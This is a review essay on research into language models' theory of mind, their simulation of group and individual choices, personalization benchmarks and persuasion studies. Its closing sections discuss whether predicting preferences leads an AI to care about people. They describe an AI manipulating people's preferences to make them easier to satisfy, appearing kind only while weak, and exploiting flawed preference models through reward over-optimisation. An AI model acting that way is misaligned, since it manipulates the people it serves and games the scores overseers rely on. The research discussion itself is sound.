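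Near the end of pretraining, the 13-billion-parameter model's accuracy abruptly rose on false-belief stories with "goes to get" and, at the same time, fell on true-belief stories with "thinks". Rivière and colleagues also plotted the model's odds for the two locations, and these shifted suddenly too, so all-or-nothing scoring can't fully explain the jump. But we would expect the same rise and fall from a model that had become more inclined to choose the old location in every story. A sudden rise in false-belief scores can therefore be partly due to a change in the model's default answer rather than a new ability.

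A reader has to follow what happens to the keys to work out what Ed believes. Rivière and colleagues therefore asked the models where the object was at the start and end of each story, who had put it in the first location, and who had moved it to the second. The 13-billion-parameter model generally learned to report the locations before it learned to track beliefs, and it was more accurate on locations than on beliefs.

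We would expect this order if tracking beliefs builds on understanding the scene. But the order alone doesn't show that the model uses its understanding of the scene to track beliefs, since it had learned grammar even earlier.

The model also failed to identify Ed as the person who had put the keys in the hall, though it could identify Seana as the person who moved them to the study. Throughout training, it favoured the second character's name for both questions. A model that always answered "Seana" would be right every time about who moved the keys, so success on that question is weak evidence that the model had followed events.

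The model also had trouble with Seana's beliefs. She moved the keys herself, so she knows where they are. But when Rivière and colleagues replaced Ed's name with hers in the last sentence, the model gave the old location a higher probability if the sentence contained "thinks". It also tended to choose the old location for Seana when Ed had missed the move.

A reader who kept track of what two people believed would not attribute one person's mistake to the other. The model's answers seem to reflect that somebody in the story is mistaken, but not reliably who. Nora could not predict what Tom will do this week if she confused his belief about the fountain pen with the shopkeeper's.

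### What reasoning fixes

Post-training made the 13-billion-parameter OLMo-2 model better at false-belief versions with "goes to get", which Rivière and colleagues consider the most informative kind, but the effect of "thinks" remained.

Across a wider range of models, Kouwenhoven and colleagues found that instruction training made the wording matter less, while training to reason step by step made it matter more. However, they measured the probability of the next word, so the reasoning models could not write out their reasoning before answering.

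In *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks*, De Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn (2026) tested GPT-5, Claude, DeepSeek R1 and Grok-3-mini with reasoning, and also Claude with its reasoning switched off. All of them answered the ordinary Sally–Anne stories perfectly, and only Grok-3-mini made a mistake on stories about what one character believes that another believes. The models also did nearly perfectly on stories with lies, jokes, sarcasm and bluffs. However, there were only a few stories of each kind, and the models had probably read about the Sally–Anne test many times.

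Ullman's altered stories may also have entered the training data, so de Haan and colleagues wrote new ones using the same kinds of changes. In one, Jake puts toys in a shoe box and writes "nike shoes" on the label himself. Without reasoning, Claude answered that Jake would believe the label, and corrected itself only when the researchers asked why. On 10 of the test's 14 questions, Claude scored 100% with reasoning and 70% without it.

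All the models did badly on the other four questions. In these stories the object is in a transparent container, or on top of a piece of furniture instead of inside it, so the returning character can see it at once. GPT-5 earned half marks on two of the questions, and the other models earned none. In one story, Lin moves a flower from the top of a chest to the top of a suitcase while Adu is at school. Claude described this as a classic false-belief task and concluded that Adu would look on the chest.

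De Haan and colleagues suspect that such stories require a mental picture of the room, which a language model lacks. But Claude may also have recognised a familiar plot and supplied the usual ending, the weakness that Ullman's changes exposed. Asking what Adu can see as he walks in could help to decide between these explanations. If Claude can't work out the scene, it should get this question wrong too. If the familiar plot misleads it, it should answer correctly and still send him to the chest. Researchers should also give the stories to people, since some people might say that Adu would go to the chest out of habit.

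Longer reasoning can also change a model's habits without making it any better at tracking beliefs. De Haan and colleagues reproduce results from Kim and others, who tested models on reworded versions of Sally–Anne stories:

| Model | False-belief accuracy | True-belief accuracy | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 38.5% | 80.5% | 59.5% |
| o3-mini, low effort | 62.5% | 65.5% | 64.0% |
| o3-mini, medium effort | 90.5% | 38.5% | 64.5% |
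| o3-mini, high effort | 99.5% | 28.5% | 64.0% |
| o1, low effort | 98.5% | 37.0% | 67.8% |
| o1, high effort | 97.0% | 49.0% | 73.0% |

GPT-4o tended to assume that characters knew the truth. As o3-mini spent more effort on reasoning, its false-belief score rose to almost 100%, but its true-belief score fell by the same amount, so its average did not change. Anyone who looked only at the false-belief scores would conclude that reasoning had solved the problem. With more reasoning effort, o1 improved overall, but it still got about half of the true-belief questions wrong.

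Reasoning helped more clearly on FANToM, a test in which people join and leave a conversation and so miss parts of it. A model passes only if it answers every question about a conversation correctly. An early version of o1 passed 44% of the time, and GPT-4o passed 11% of the time. This scoring makes small differences in accuracy look large, but it rewards consistency, which de Haan and colleagues think is the main thing reasoning improves.

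### Seeing, knowing and wanting

In most of these stories, the question is where somebody will look for an object. Tong and colleagues gathered 46 kinds of task, mostly from psychology, that also cover emotions, desires, intentions and perception. They turned these tasks into more than 8,000 multiple-choice questions in Chinese and English, and gave them to 22 models released between July 2023 and late 2025. The models had to answer without writing out any reasoning. With four options, random guessing would get 25% right.

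Llama 2 models scored between 45% and 55%, while GPT-5.1 and Qwen3-Max scored above 80%. Within a model family, larger models did better than smaller ones of about the same age. But a Qwen2.5 model with 7 billion parameters beat a Llama 2 model with 13 billion, so better training can outweigh a difference in size.

Models now get nearly perfect scores on many older kinds of test. They did far worse on questions about perception, such as what a scene looks like from another person's position. Their median score on these questions was about 20%, which is below chance, although the people who checked the questions always agreed on the answers. Such a low score suggests that the models often chose the same plausible wrong answer.

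GPT-5.1 also scored only 62% on a task about judging whether people know something from what they have been able to see, a skill children master early. It scored 96% on a task about hidden emotions, which children master much later. The low score is more striking because the test should have favoured GPT-5.1. The model had helped to write most of the questions, and the researchers revised or dropped those on which its answers differed from people's.

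Tong and colleagues see Moravec's paradox in these results. As with picking up tables, the reason may be a lack of text, since people rarely mention that someone who looks into a box will know what is in it.

The results on desires matter most for preference modelling. Tong and colleagues included a written version of Repacholi and Gopnik's experiment with crackers and broccoli. The models averaged about 60% on it, compared with 95% on questions about a person who has several desires. Llama 2 7B scored below 20%, possibly because it chose the food that most people like, much as the 14-month-olds in the original experiment offered the adult the food they themselves liked.

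Some models do better on the tasks that children master later. Qwen-7B-Chat, an early model, scored 5% on the food task and 71% on hidden emotions, and its scores mostly rose across the tasks that children master in between. A network may learn about scenes before beliefs, but it need not learn abilities in the same overall order as a child.

Models also have trouble inferring people's goals from their actions. Kim and others used MMToM-QA, a test made up of descriptions of a person in a home and questions about that person's beliefs and goals. The early version of o1 answered 96% of the belief questions correctly but only 51% of the goal questions, and no model tested got much more than 60% of the goal questions right. Inferring goals is closer than the Sally–Anne test to what Nora has to do when she works out what Tom would like.

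The newest models in these comparisons date from late 2025. By then, the best models could handle the standard stories and most of Ullman's altered versions, but they still had difficulty when a character could see the truth or already knew it. Newer models may have overcome some of these failures.

### Stating a belief and using it

A model might correctly state what somebody believes but fail to use this when predicting what that person will do. Gu and others built the SimpleToM benchmark in 2024 to expose this gap. The keys story allows a rough version of the same comparison, because completing "Ed thinks the keys are in the" requires stating Ed's belief, while completing "Ed goes to get the keys from the" requires predicting his action.

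When Ed had missed the move, the 7-billion-parameter OLMo-2 model stated his belief correctly 56% of the time but predicted his action correctly only 4% of the time. The 32-billion-parameter model stated his belief correctly 98% of the time and predicted his action correctly 83% of the time. Larger models seem to be better at predicting actions from beliefs they can already state.

The word "thinks" accounts for much of this difference, since it raises the score for stated beliefs regardless of what Ed has seen. In the two larger models, what Ed had seen affected the predicted action more than the stated belief. Only the model with 7 billion parameters showed a clear gap in the expected direction after accounting for the true-belief versions. A test of whether models apply what they can state should therefore include characters with true beliefs as well as false ones.

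Predicting that Ed will search the hall for his keys is also different from helping him find them. A household assistant with the same information could tell him that they are in the study, but a model could complete all 192 stories correctly and still not do this.

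## Does scale improve the prediction of what people choose?

Larger language models are better at predicting how a group of people will divide between several options. Scale less reliably improves predictions of what one person will choose, which also depend on what information the model has about that person and how well it uses that information.

### Right about the group, wrong about Tom

Suppose 100 customers each choose between a bottle of whisky and a fountain pen. Sixty take the whisky, forty take the pen, and all of them would make the same choice again. A model that gives every customer a 60% chance of choosing the whisky predicts the group's split exactly, but it doesn't distinguish the customers who want pens from those who want whisky. Its best guess for each customer is the whisky, which is wrong for forty of them, so it predicts individual choices no better than always guessing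 the more popular item.

Reasonable guesses about individuals can also add up to a bad prediction for the group. If the model has to pick one present for each customer, it picks the whisky all 100 times. Sixty of those guesses are right, but a shop that used them to order stock would have no pens for the other 40 customers. Researchers therefore usually count correct answers when they test predictions about individuals, but compare the predicted and actual distributions of answers when they test predictions about groups.

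### Twenty datasets and one score

Many tests of behaviour simulation concern groups, because social scientists would like to use language models in place of some surveys and experiments. *SIMBENCH* (Hu, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) combines 20 datasets of answers to multiple-choice questions from participants in more than 130 countries. Some participants answered opinion surveys, while others chose between gambles, faced moral dilemmas, rated jokes or filled in personality questionnaires. The researchers asked 45 models to predict what share of each group chose each answer. About half of the questions concerned everyone in a dataset, and the rest a narrower group, such as people aged 30 to 49.

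The score depends on the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the differences between the real and predicted shares. Suppose 70% of people choose the first of two answers, and a model predicts 60%. The distance is 0.1. Someone who knew nothing and predicted an even split would be off by 0.2. The score is the percentage of the ignorant guess's error that the model avoids:

100 × (1 − 0.1/0.2) = 50

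A perfect prediction scores 100, and a negative score means the model did worse than guessing an even split. In practice, Hu and colleagues divide by the even-split guess's average error over the whole dataset, because its error on a single question is zero when people split evenly.

The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored 40.8. GPT-4.1 scored 34.6, and ten of the 45 models scored below zero. These models date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may do better.

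### What would ten times the parameters buy?

Scores rose roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the number of parameters, so each tenfold increase added about the same number of points. The published scores give a rough slope for three series of models:

| Series | Smallest model compared | Largest model | Gain per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, instruction-tuned | 8 billion parameters: −0.2 | 405 billion: 28.4 | 17 points |
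| Qwen2.5, instruction-tuned | 7 billion: 6.4 | 72 billion: 27.6 | 21 points |
| Qwen2.5, pretrained only | 7 billion: 8.8 | 72 billion: 13.3 | 5 points |

If the first trend continued, a Llama model with 4 trillion parameters would score about 45. A score of 100 would take nearly 20,000 times as many parameters as the largest Llama has now, so nobody will reach it by increasing size alone.

The slopes are also less steady than a log-linear trend would be. Two thirds of the gain in the instruction-tuned Qwen series came between 7 and 14 billion parameters. From 14 to 72 billion, the slope was only about 10 points per tenfold increase in parameters. A Qwen model with 720 billion parameters might therefore score 37 or 49, depending on which part of the line we extend. Google's instruction-tuned Gemma with 27 billion parameters did no better than the one with 12 billion, and the pretrained Llama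 with 70 billion did slightly worse than the one with 8 billion.

Part of the steep slope for instruction-tuned models may come from how they had to answer. They wrote their predictions as percentages, whereas the researchers took the pretrained models' predictions from the probabilities those models gave each option. A small instruction-tuned model may score below zero because it is bad at writing sensible percentages, whatever it has learned about people. Larger models may write better percentages and also have learned more about people. Written percentages were still the fairer test for instruction-tuned models, since these models did much worse when the researchers used their probabilities instead.

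### Consensus, disagreement and reasoning

Instruction tuning helped most on questions where people largely agreed. Hu and colleagues compared 13 pretrained models with their instruction-tuned versions and sorted the questions by entropy, a measure of how evenly people divided. Entropy runs from 0 when everyone gives the same answer to 1 when every answer is equally popular. The improvement was up to 40 points on the questions with the most agreement, shrank steadily as people disagreed more, and disappeared at an entropy of about 0.8, which is a split of about 76 to 24 when there are two possible answers. On more evenly divided questions, instruction tuning made the predictions worse.

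They attribute this to post-training, which teaches a model to concentrate its probability on the answer that raters like best, whereas pretraining teaches it to spread its probability over everything people might write. In a statistical analysis, these narrower predictions lowered scores by an estimated 1.7 points on average, while post-training's other effects raised them by 6.5 points, probably by making models follow the instructions better. The estimate depends on the analysis having controlled for everything else that matters, but it would explain why the best simulators are instruction-tuned even though instruction tuning makes predictions worse on questions that divide people.

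The Centaur models are Llama models that Binz and others fine-tuned on human behaviour from a large collection of psychology experiments. This fine-tuning raised the 70-billion-parameter model's score from 1.2 to 8.5, mostly by preserving its ability to predict disagreement, whereas ordinary instruction tuning raised it to 16.6. The 8-billion-parameter Centaur scored 14.5, so the larger one did not benefit from its size here.

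The five best models did fairly well on surveys of opinions and worse on tests where people had to make a choice, such as between two gambles. When predicting how people rate jokes, how manipulative they say they are, or whether they believe in conspiracies, the models often did worse than a guess that split people evenly among the possible answers. Their scores also fell when they were asked about a narrower group, by 9.9 points when the question specified how religious the people were and by 1.2 when it specified their gender. The researchers chose questions on which groups differ, so the drop would probably be smaller on ordinary questions.

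More reasoning before answering made almost no difference. OpenAI's o4-mini scored 27.8 with low reasoning effort and 29.0 with high, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score fell from 40.8 to 39.5 when it had 4,000 tokens to reason. Asking GPT-4.1 to think step by step lowered its score by 1.4 points, and DeepSeek-V3's barely changed. Hu and colleagues suspect that careful deliberation is a poor model of people who answer quickly and by habit. That is plausible for gambles, but reasoning might help with questions that require combining several facts about a group. An average over all 20 datasets could hide such a benefit.

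### A controlled test of computation

The models in SimBench differ in training data and design as well as size. *Will Scaling Improve Social Simulation with LLMs?* (Ziems, Held and colleagues, 2026) removes most of these differences by using 85 models with the same design, pretrained on the same web text. The models have 0.2 to 12 billion parameters and were trained with 10^18 to 10^20 operations. At each level of computation, some models are smaller and read more text, while others are larger and read less. The researchers used the best balance of size and text at each level to see how much computation itself helps.

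They tested three kinds of prediction:

- How a group answers questions from the World Values Survey. Each group shares seven characteristics, including country, age, education and religiosity.
- What a participant in a psychology experiment does next, given that person's earlier choices and rewards. The experiments come from Psych-101, the collection used to train Centaur.
- How an American answered a question in 2019, given his or her answers in earlier rounds of the same survey, which began in 1986.

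The first of these concerns groups, while the other two concern individuals and give the model a record of what the person has already done, much as Nora can remember Tom's past choices.

Error fell steadily on all three as computation increased. A simple power law explained 97% of the variation in error for the psychology experiments, 88% for the American survey and 85% for the World Values Survey. The regularity of the improvement surprised Ziems and colleagues because nobody had trained these models to simulate people.

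Lower error does not always mean more correct predictions, and the models in this suite are too weak to show how error relates to accuracy. The researchers therefore tested 35 larger open models, with up to 70 billion parameters, and used the results to convert error into accuracy. They chose pretrained models because post-training narrows the range of answers a model predicts.

### Which choices become more predictable?

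Scale helped most in experiments where people repeatedly chose between options with fixed, unrelated payoffs and learned from experience which paid best. Larger models can learn the payoffs from the same record and so make similar choices. Scale also helped in an experiment on how shoppers use reviews of varying trustworthiness.

Ziems and colleagues do not expect scale alone to improve predictions in at least a third of the psychology experiments. In seven of these, lower error was only weakly related to higher accuracy. These seven include studies of how people choose between risky gambles, how they learn new tasks without forgetting old ones, and how their patience affects their willingness to explore. In an eighth experiment, where the payoffs of different options were related and people could generalise from one to another, error did not fall as computation increased.

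Ziems and colleagues fine-tuned seven models, with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters, on Psych-101 to test whether the models only needed more training. They then examined five of the experiments where scale had helped least. Larger models did significantly better on only one of these, the study of patience. They also did better on both comparison experiments, so the training could reveal a benefit from size. Ziems and colleagues conclude that in three of the four experiments without a significant improvement, people use shortcuts that larger models do not learn to imitate. They draw no conclusion from the fourth, a study of how people learn related tasks, because its results may only be noise.

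People may also choose inconsistently in some of these experiments. The same person can be cautious about a gamble in one session and bold in the next, which limits how accurately any model can predict their choices, just as disagreement among raters limits a preference model. A flat line could therefore mean that the smallest model had already learned most of what was predictable. Asking the same people to make the same choices twice would show how much room for improvement is left.

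Scale may also improve predictions in the experiment with related payoffs. Among the larger open models, those with better scores on general benchmarks made smaller errors on it. The flat line in the controlled suite may therefore only show that 10^20 operations are too few for an improvement to appear.

For the World Values Survey, the clearest differences were between countries. General benchmark scores explained 60% of the variation in how well the open models predicted Canadians' answers, but only 8% for Myanmar and 6% for Pakistan. A sample of web text contained 27,107 mentions of large Canadian cities and 761 of cities in Myanmar. The more often a country's cities were mentioned, the more closely prediction accuracy tended to track general ability. This fits the view that models learn about people mainly from what people write.

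Ziems and colleagues infer that predictions for poorly represented populations will improve more slowly, but a weak link with benchmark scores doesn't show this by itself. In the controlled suite, prediction error for Myanmar fell steadily as computation increased, and the fitted line explained 90% of the variation. A general benchmark may be a poor guide to how much text about Myanmar a model was trained on.

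### How far can we trust the forecast?

The study's forecasts are very different for the three kinds of prediction:

| Prediction | Best open model | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Answers of groups in Myanmar | Error of 0.48 | Error close to zero with 83 times the computation |
| Choices in one learning experiment | 72% correct | 90% correct with about 40 times the computation |
| Answers of individual Americans in 2019 | 65% correct | 70% correct with over 1,000 times the computation, and never more than about 77% |

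The forecast for Myanmar is too optimistic. It assumes that each tenfold increase in computation subtracts 0.25 from the error, so that 83 times the computation removes all 0.48. Continuing the same line would soon make the error negative, which is impossible for this measure. Under the power law that the researchers describe, if 0.25 is its exponent, the error would instead fall to:

0.48 × 83^(−0.25) ≈ 0.16

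That would still be a large improvement, but not a perfect prediction.

The ceiling of 77% for individual Americans, by contrast, looks too low. It seems to come from extending the straight line between error and accuracy to an error of zero. But a model with no error would give every correct answer a probability of 100%, and so be right every time. The line must therefore bend at some unknown point. A figure of 65% is also hard to judge without knowing how often people gave the same answer in 2019 as they had in the previous round.

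All three forecasts extend the trend a long way. The best model on the American survey, Yi 1.5, has 34 billion parameters and was trained on 3.6 trillion tokens. Its training took roughly 7,000 times as much computation as that of the largest models in the controlled suite. Ziems and colleagues cite a forecast that remained accurate over a 300-fold increase in computation, but it was a forecast of a model's loss, which is much easier to predict than performance on a particular task. They advise readers to treat their own figures as rough magnitudes.

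### Where the two studies agree

Both studies found that larger models simulate people better, that broad knowledge helps more than skill at mathematics or programming, and that some populations are much harder to predict than others. They differ on how much pretraining alone can achieve. In SimBench, the pretrained Qwen models improved by only about 5 points from 7 to 72 billion parameters, while Ziems and colleagues expect rapid progress on most opinions and behaviour.

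Different measures of error could explain some of this. The World Values Survey test uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which heavily penalises a model for giving almost no probability to an answer that some people choose. Suppose 10% of people choose the second of two answers, and a larger model raises its probability from 0.1% to 1%. The divergence falls by about 0.22, nearly half of the error for Myanmar, while SimBench's distance falls only from 0.099 to 0.090. A model that has only learned to avoid near-zero probabilities can therefore improve a lot on the divergence but hardly at all on SimBench's distance.

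Behaviour was harder to predict than opinions in SimBench, but predictions of behaviour improved most regularly with computation in the later study. These findings are compatible because performance can improve regularly and still be poor. The models in the later study could also see what each participant had already chosen, while models in SimBench were given only a description of the group.

Hu and colleagues found a correlation of 0.94 between SimBench scores and scores on a test of difficult knowledge questions. In the later study, correlations with general ability ranged from 0 to 0.85 across tasks. The 0.94 correlation is based on only eight models and on scores averaged over many datasets, and this averaging hides the tasks on which general ability doesn't help.

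### Three tests of predicting one person

Researchers who study how well models adapt to individuals have reached conflicting conclusions about size. Tao, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *PersonaFeedback*, found that larger open models did better. Zhang, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *LUNAR*, concluded that size is not decisive. In *PersonaMem-v2*, a small model with the right training beat GPT-5, as Jiang, Yuan and colleagues (2025) report. The three tests set quite different problems:

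| | PersonaFeedback | LUNAR | PersonaMem-v2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the model knows about the person | A written description | 12 weeks of records from everyday apps | Long chats that reveal preferences in passing |
| What it has to do | Choose the better of two answers | Write an answer | Choose from four answers, or write one |
| Who decides what is right | The majority of nine people | GPT-5.1, on a scale from 1 to 5 | An answer key for choices, GPT-5 for written answers |

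In PersonaFeedback, Qwen2.5 models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters chose correctly 71.4%, 76.0% and 77.6% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The gain was largest, at 11 points, on questions of medium difficulty written for a particular person. Reasoning models did no better than ordinary chatbots. The reasoning model o3-mini scored 79.9%, and GPT-4.1 scored 80.0%.

This tests whether the model can apply information it already has. If the description mentions that Tom collects fountain pens, the model only has to pick the answer that takes that into account. Some of the easy questions can be answered without using the description, because choosing the answer that another model rated as more verbose was right 84% of the time on the easy questions written for a particular person. The nine people who judged the answers were deciding what would suit someone like Tom, and Tom himself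 might have disagreed.

LUNAR requires a model to find the relevant information before it answers. Each of its 150 simulated users has about 950 records of shopping, meals, housing and travel, and only a few matter for any question. The scores of Qwen3 models rose from 1.81 with 0.6 billion parameters to 2.56 with 8 billion and 2.60 with 14 billion, then fell to 2.42 with 32 billion. When Zhang and colleagues supplied only the relevant records, all four models improved, and the largest gained the most. But it scored 3.12, below the 3.27 of the 14-billion-parameter model, so difficulty finding the records can't fully explain why the largest model did worse.

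Newer training seems to matter more than size. A Qwen3.6 model with 35 billion parameters scored 3.63, slightly above the 3.54 of a Qwen3.5 model with 397 billion. But a lower score for one larger model is weak evidence that size has stopped helping in general. The judge's rankings of the answers also match people's rankings only about 77% of the time.

PersonaMem-v2 is harder in a different way, because users reveal their preferences only indirectly. A user might ask a chatbot to improve an email that reveals what he likes to eat. The model has to infer this preference, retain it through thousands of words about other things, and use it when he later asks for a restaurant. GPT-5 variants were right 40–55% of the time, while the paper's abstract gives a range of 37–48% for the leading models. Guessing on the four-option questions would give 25%.

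Jiang and colleagues then trained a Qwen3 model with only 4 billion parameters on similar questions, rewarding it for answers that fitted the user. It reached 53%. A version that kept short notes about each user, instead of rereading the whole history, reached 55%. The training and test questions came from the same process, so the model may have learned how these simulated users reveal their preferences, which may differ from how real users do. Still, the result shows that the larger models had enough parameters to do better.

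Models with strong reasoning did best on PersonaMem-v2, but reasoning brought no clear benefit on PersonaFeedback. This makes sense if reasoning helps a model work out what someone prefers but adds little when the preference is already written down.

All three results could be true. Suppose a model has to find the evidence, work out the preference and apply it, and a mistake at any step makes the answer wrong. If a larger model raises the chance of applying a preference correctly from 80% to 95%, it gains 15 percentage points on a test that states the preference. If both models find and interpret the evidence only half the time, the same improvement raises overall accuracy from 40% to 47.5%. A larger model that was also slightly worse at searching long records might not improve at all.

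Knowing what most people like may also make it harder to recognise unusual preferences. On PersonaMem-v2, models did worse when a user's preferences went against the stereotype for their background or had changed over time.

### Do individuals agree with the crowd?

A good prediction of what a group prefers may not hold for each person in it, because people's preferences differ. In *Personalized Benchmarking*, Gârbacea, Wang and Tan (2026) studied the 115 Chatbot Arena users who had made at least 25 comparisons. They ranked the chatbots separately by each user's votes and compared each ranking with the one based on everyone's votes. On a scale where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation, the average correlation was 0.04. For 57% of users it was below 0.1.

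That figure comes from the Bradley–Terry model. When the researchers applied Elo ratings, a system designed for chess, to the same votes, the average correlation was 0.43. The votes didn't change, so much of the apparent disagreement depends on the method.

Each user also provided very little data. The average user asked 59 questions, and there were 20 chatbots, so each chatbot appeared in about six of that user's comparisons. Even if the user and the crowd would both prefer a certain chatbot 60% of the time, it has a 46% chance of winning no more than three of its six comparisons. Many users with ordinary tastes would therefore produce unusual rankings.

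The Bradley–Terry model is especially vulnerable to this. Without correction, it gives an infinite rating to a chatbot that has won all of its few comparisons, whereas Elo ratings start equal and move a little after each vote. Gârbacea and colleagues take the lower correlation as a sign that the Bradley–Terry model is more sensitive to individual taste, but it may only be more sensitive to chance. They could check by splitting each user's votes in half and ranking the chatbots separately from each half. If a user's two rankings correlated no better with each other than with the crowd's ranking, the low correlation would be little evidence of individual taste.

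Users also ask about different things. A programmer and a novelist might rank chatbots differently because some chatbots write better code and others better stories, even if they would both agree about any given answer. The study finds large differences in topics and writing style. It gives good reason to doubt that one ranking suits everybody, but it doesn't show how much people's underlying preferences differ.

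### Persuasion as a practical test

Persuasion is a practical test of social ability because a persuader should benefit from knowing what the listener wants and believes. Ziems and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Hackenburg and others that found starkly diminishing returns from scale. In June 2026, however, Hackenburg and others reported in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* that AI systems had beaten champion debaters and were nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at persuading people to donate real money.

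The two results are compatible because the first compares models with one another and the second compares AI systems with people. Each increase in size could add less persuasiveness than the last, and the largest models could still be more persuasive than human experts. But factors other than size could also have changed between the two studies. Developers can train a model specifically to persuade, or give it better instructions. A system that holds a conversation can answer objections that a single message would leave unanswered. It can also recall relevant facts faster than any canvasser.

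None of these advantages requires the system to understand the person it is talking to. It might succeed by giving everyone the same clear, well-supported argument. To test this, researchers could give the system accurate information about half of its listeners and, for the other half, information about somebody else. If it was equally persuasive with both groups, its success would not depend on using that information to model what each listener wanted.

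## Does a better model of preferences make a system act on them?

A system may predict what people want without caring whether they get it. According to Sotala's preference fulfilment hypothesis, the step from predicting to caring is small, because a mind that can already simulate another person needs only an extra component that makes it value whatever the simulated person would prefer. For example, Nora can use her idea of Tom's mind to predict that he would choose the pen over the whisky. If she cares about him, that prediction also leads her to hope he gets the pen.

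Sotala thinks people have a weak form of this motive in nearly all their dealings with others. For example, they like holding a door open for a stranger in a city they will never visit again. If AI systems can acquire the motive as easily, making them better at following instructions will be most of the work of making them kind, because following instructions well requires a good simulation of the person who gave them.

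### The extra component

Steven Byrnes, a researcher who works on how social instincts arise, replied in the same discussion that the extra component is the hard part. Sotala had not explained what it is, how it works, or whether it would still work in unfamiliar situations when a system is trying hard to score well. Byrnes added that the same argument applies to other motives. An advanced AI system will have a clear concept of not killing everyone, so by Sotala's reasoning it needs only a small addition to value that too. The argument makes every goal a system can understand look easy to instil, so it gives no particular reason to expect kindness.

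For a system to care about people in the way Sotala describes, some mechanism has to identify which of its thoughts simulate what another person wants. The system also has to handle difficult cases as a human would. People are sometimes glad afterwards that they did something unpleasant, but a brainwashed person is also glad afterwards, so the system can't use later approval as the test. A drunk man may want things that he would refuse when sober.

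Sotala answered that nobody would write the component by hand. Language models develop internal features because these help them predict text. He suspects that the motive would develop just as naturally in systems trained to predict and please people, given some combination of network design and reward that he could not specify.

Byrnes agreed that a network might contain the right representation, but finding it would not show which reward would make the network act on it. He thought that GPT-3 probably represented what people want far better than a toddler does. Sotala holds that even infants can have the motive to act on what others want. If GPT-3 lacks that motive, the reason can't be that toddlers model other people better.

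Byrnes imagined a more direct method: find the network activity associated with a concept such as human flourishing, and make the system treat that concept as very good. He compared this to hearing from the person you most admire that the moon is wonderful. You would probably look at the moon more and strongly oppose anyone who planned to blow it up. But he found it very hard to predict what a powerful system that valued human flourishing this way would do. Researchers can already change a model's decisions by adding a direction for some value to its hidden state, but this is far from giving it a lasting motive.

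### Kindness between unequals

Another participant in the discussion doubted that a system's kindness would survive a large increase in its power. Among agents of similar strength, many different aims lead to kind behaviour. A shopkeeper who cares about his customers treats them well, and so does one who only wants them to come back. An observer could not tell which one cared until one of them no longer needed customers.

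Developers may face the same difficulty because they train AI systems while the systems are still fairly weak. A system might learn to care about people, or it might learn something that resembles caring only while the system has little power. For example, a system that aims to satisfy people's preferences could change those preferences into ones that are easier to satisfy, or stop them from changing.

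Sotala agreed that this would not be true kindness, which he thought must respect people's wish for their preferences to keep developing. He asked his critic to imagine the kindest and wisest person they knew becoming far more powerful than anyone else, without the drives that lead people to abuse power. He found it at least plausible that this person would remain kind. The thought experiment starts with someone who is already kind, so it supports the claim that a kind person can stay kind after gaining power, but it leaves open whether training can produce kindness. Sotala did not expect training to do so automatically.

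A third participant pointed out that real empathy can still lead to strange compromises. People who love cats do not want them to torment mice, although many cats enjoy it. With better technology, we might give cats artificial mice that feel nothing, which would in a sense deceive the cats. An AI system that cared about humans might make similar compromises over what we want, and we might dislike them as much as the cats would.

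### When a higher score means a worse answer

Sotala suggested training systems to predict and please people, which is close to what developers already do with preference models. This training risks over-optimisation, where higher scores no longer mean better answers.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Having people judge every answer would have been too expensive, so they used a fixed "gold" preference model instead. They trained other preference models, the proxies, on comparisons labelled by the gold model. They then selected chatbot answers that scored well with a proxy, or trained the chatbot to produce such answers, and checked how the gold model scored them.

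They described the results with two formulas, one for each way of optimising. In best-of-N sampling, the chatbot writes N answers and the system returns the one that the proxy scores highest. In reinforcement learning, training changes the chatbot itself so that it writes answers with higher scores. R is the gain in true reward, meaning the gold model's score, over the original chatbot:

best-of-N: R = d(α − βd)

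reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

The distance d measures how far optimisation has moved the chatbot from where it started. It is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the new distribution of answers and the original one. The constant α determines how quickly true reward rises at first, and β determines how strongly the proxy's errors reduce it. Both constants depend on the method, the proxy's size and the amount of data it was trained on.

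For best-of-N sampling, the divergence has a simple formula:

KL = log N − (N − 1)/N

Suppose α is 1 and β is 0.2. These are invented values, but they show the typical shape:

| Number of answers, N | KL | Distance, d | Gain in true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 1.35 | 0.99 |
| 100 | 3.62 | 1.90 | 1.18 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 2.43 | 1.25 |
| 10,000 | 8.21 | 2.87 | 1.22 |
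| 1,000,000 | 12.82 | 3.58 | 1.02 |

The gain is largest when d = α/(2β) = 2.5, which corresponds to about 1,400 answers. With more answers, the winner's proxy score keeps rising but its true reward falls, because the winner is more likely to be an answer whose proxy score is far too high. At about 200 billion answers the gain would be zero, so picking an answer at random would work as well.

Under the formula for reinforcement learning, true reward is highest when d = e^(α/β − 1). After the peak, it falls more slowly than in best-of-N sampling. The whole gain disappears at about 2.7 times the peak distance in reinforcement learning, compared with twice the peak distance in best-of-N sampling. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning needed more divergence than best-of-N sampling both to improve the answers and to over-optimise them.

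Using a larger chatbot did not prevent the problem. Larger chatbots gave better answers overall and gained less from optimisation, but they reached their best true reward at about the same distance as smaller ones, with about the same gap between the proxy's score and the gold model's. This is a direct reason to doubt that scale alone leads a system to serve people better, since a more capable chatbot trained on a flawed score still learns to exploit the flaws.

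Developers often try to prevent over-optimisation by penalising the chatbot for moving away from its starting point. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, this penalty raised the chatbot's proxy score at a given distance from that point, but did not measurably improve the true reward.

Over-optimisation also occurs in methods such as direct preference optimisation, which don't use a separate preference model. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) measured how often GPT-4 preferred a trained chatbot's answers to human ones. The formula for over-optimisation in reinforcement learning fitted these results well, with half the typical error of a quadratic curve in KL. Correcting for answer length did not reduce over-optimisation and may have made it worse. Smaller chatbots relied more on simple features such as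 length, so size may help a system avoid the crudest mistakes.

### What more comparisons buy

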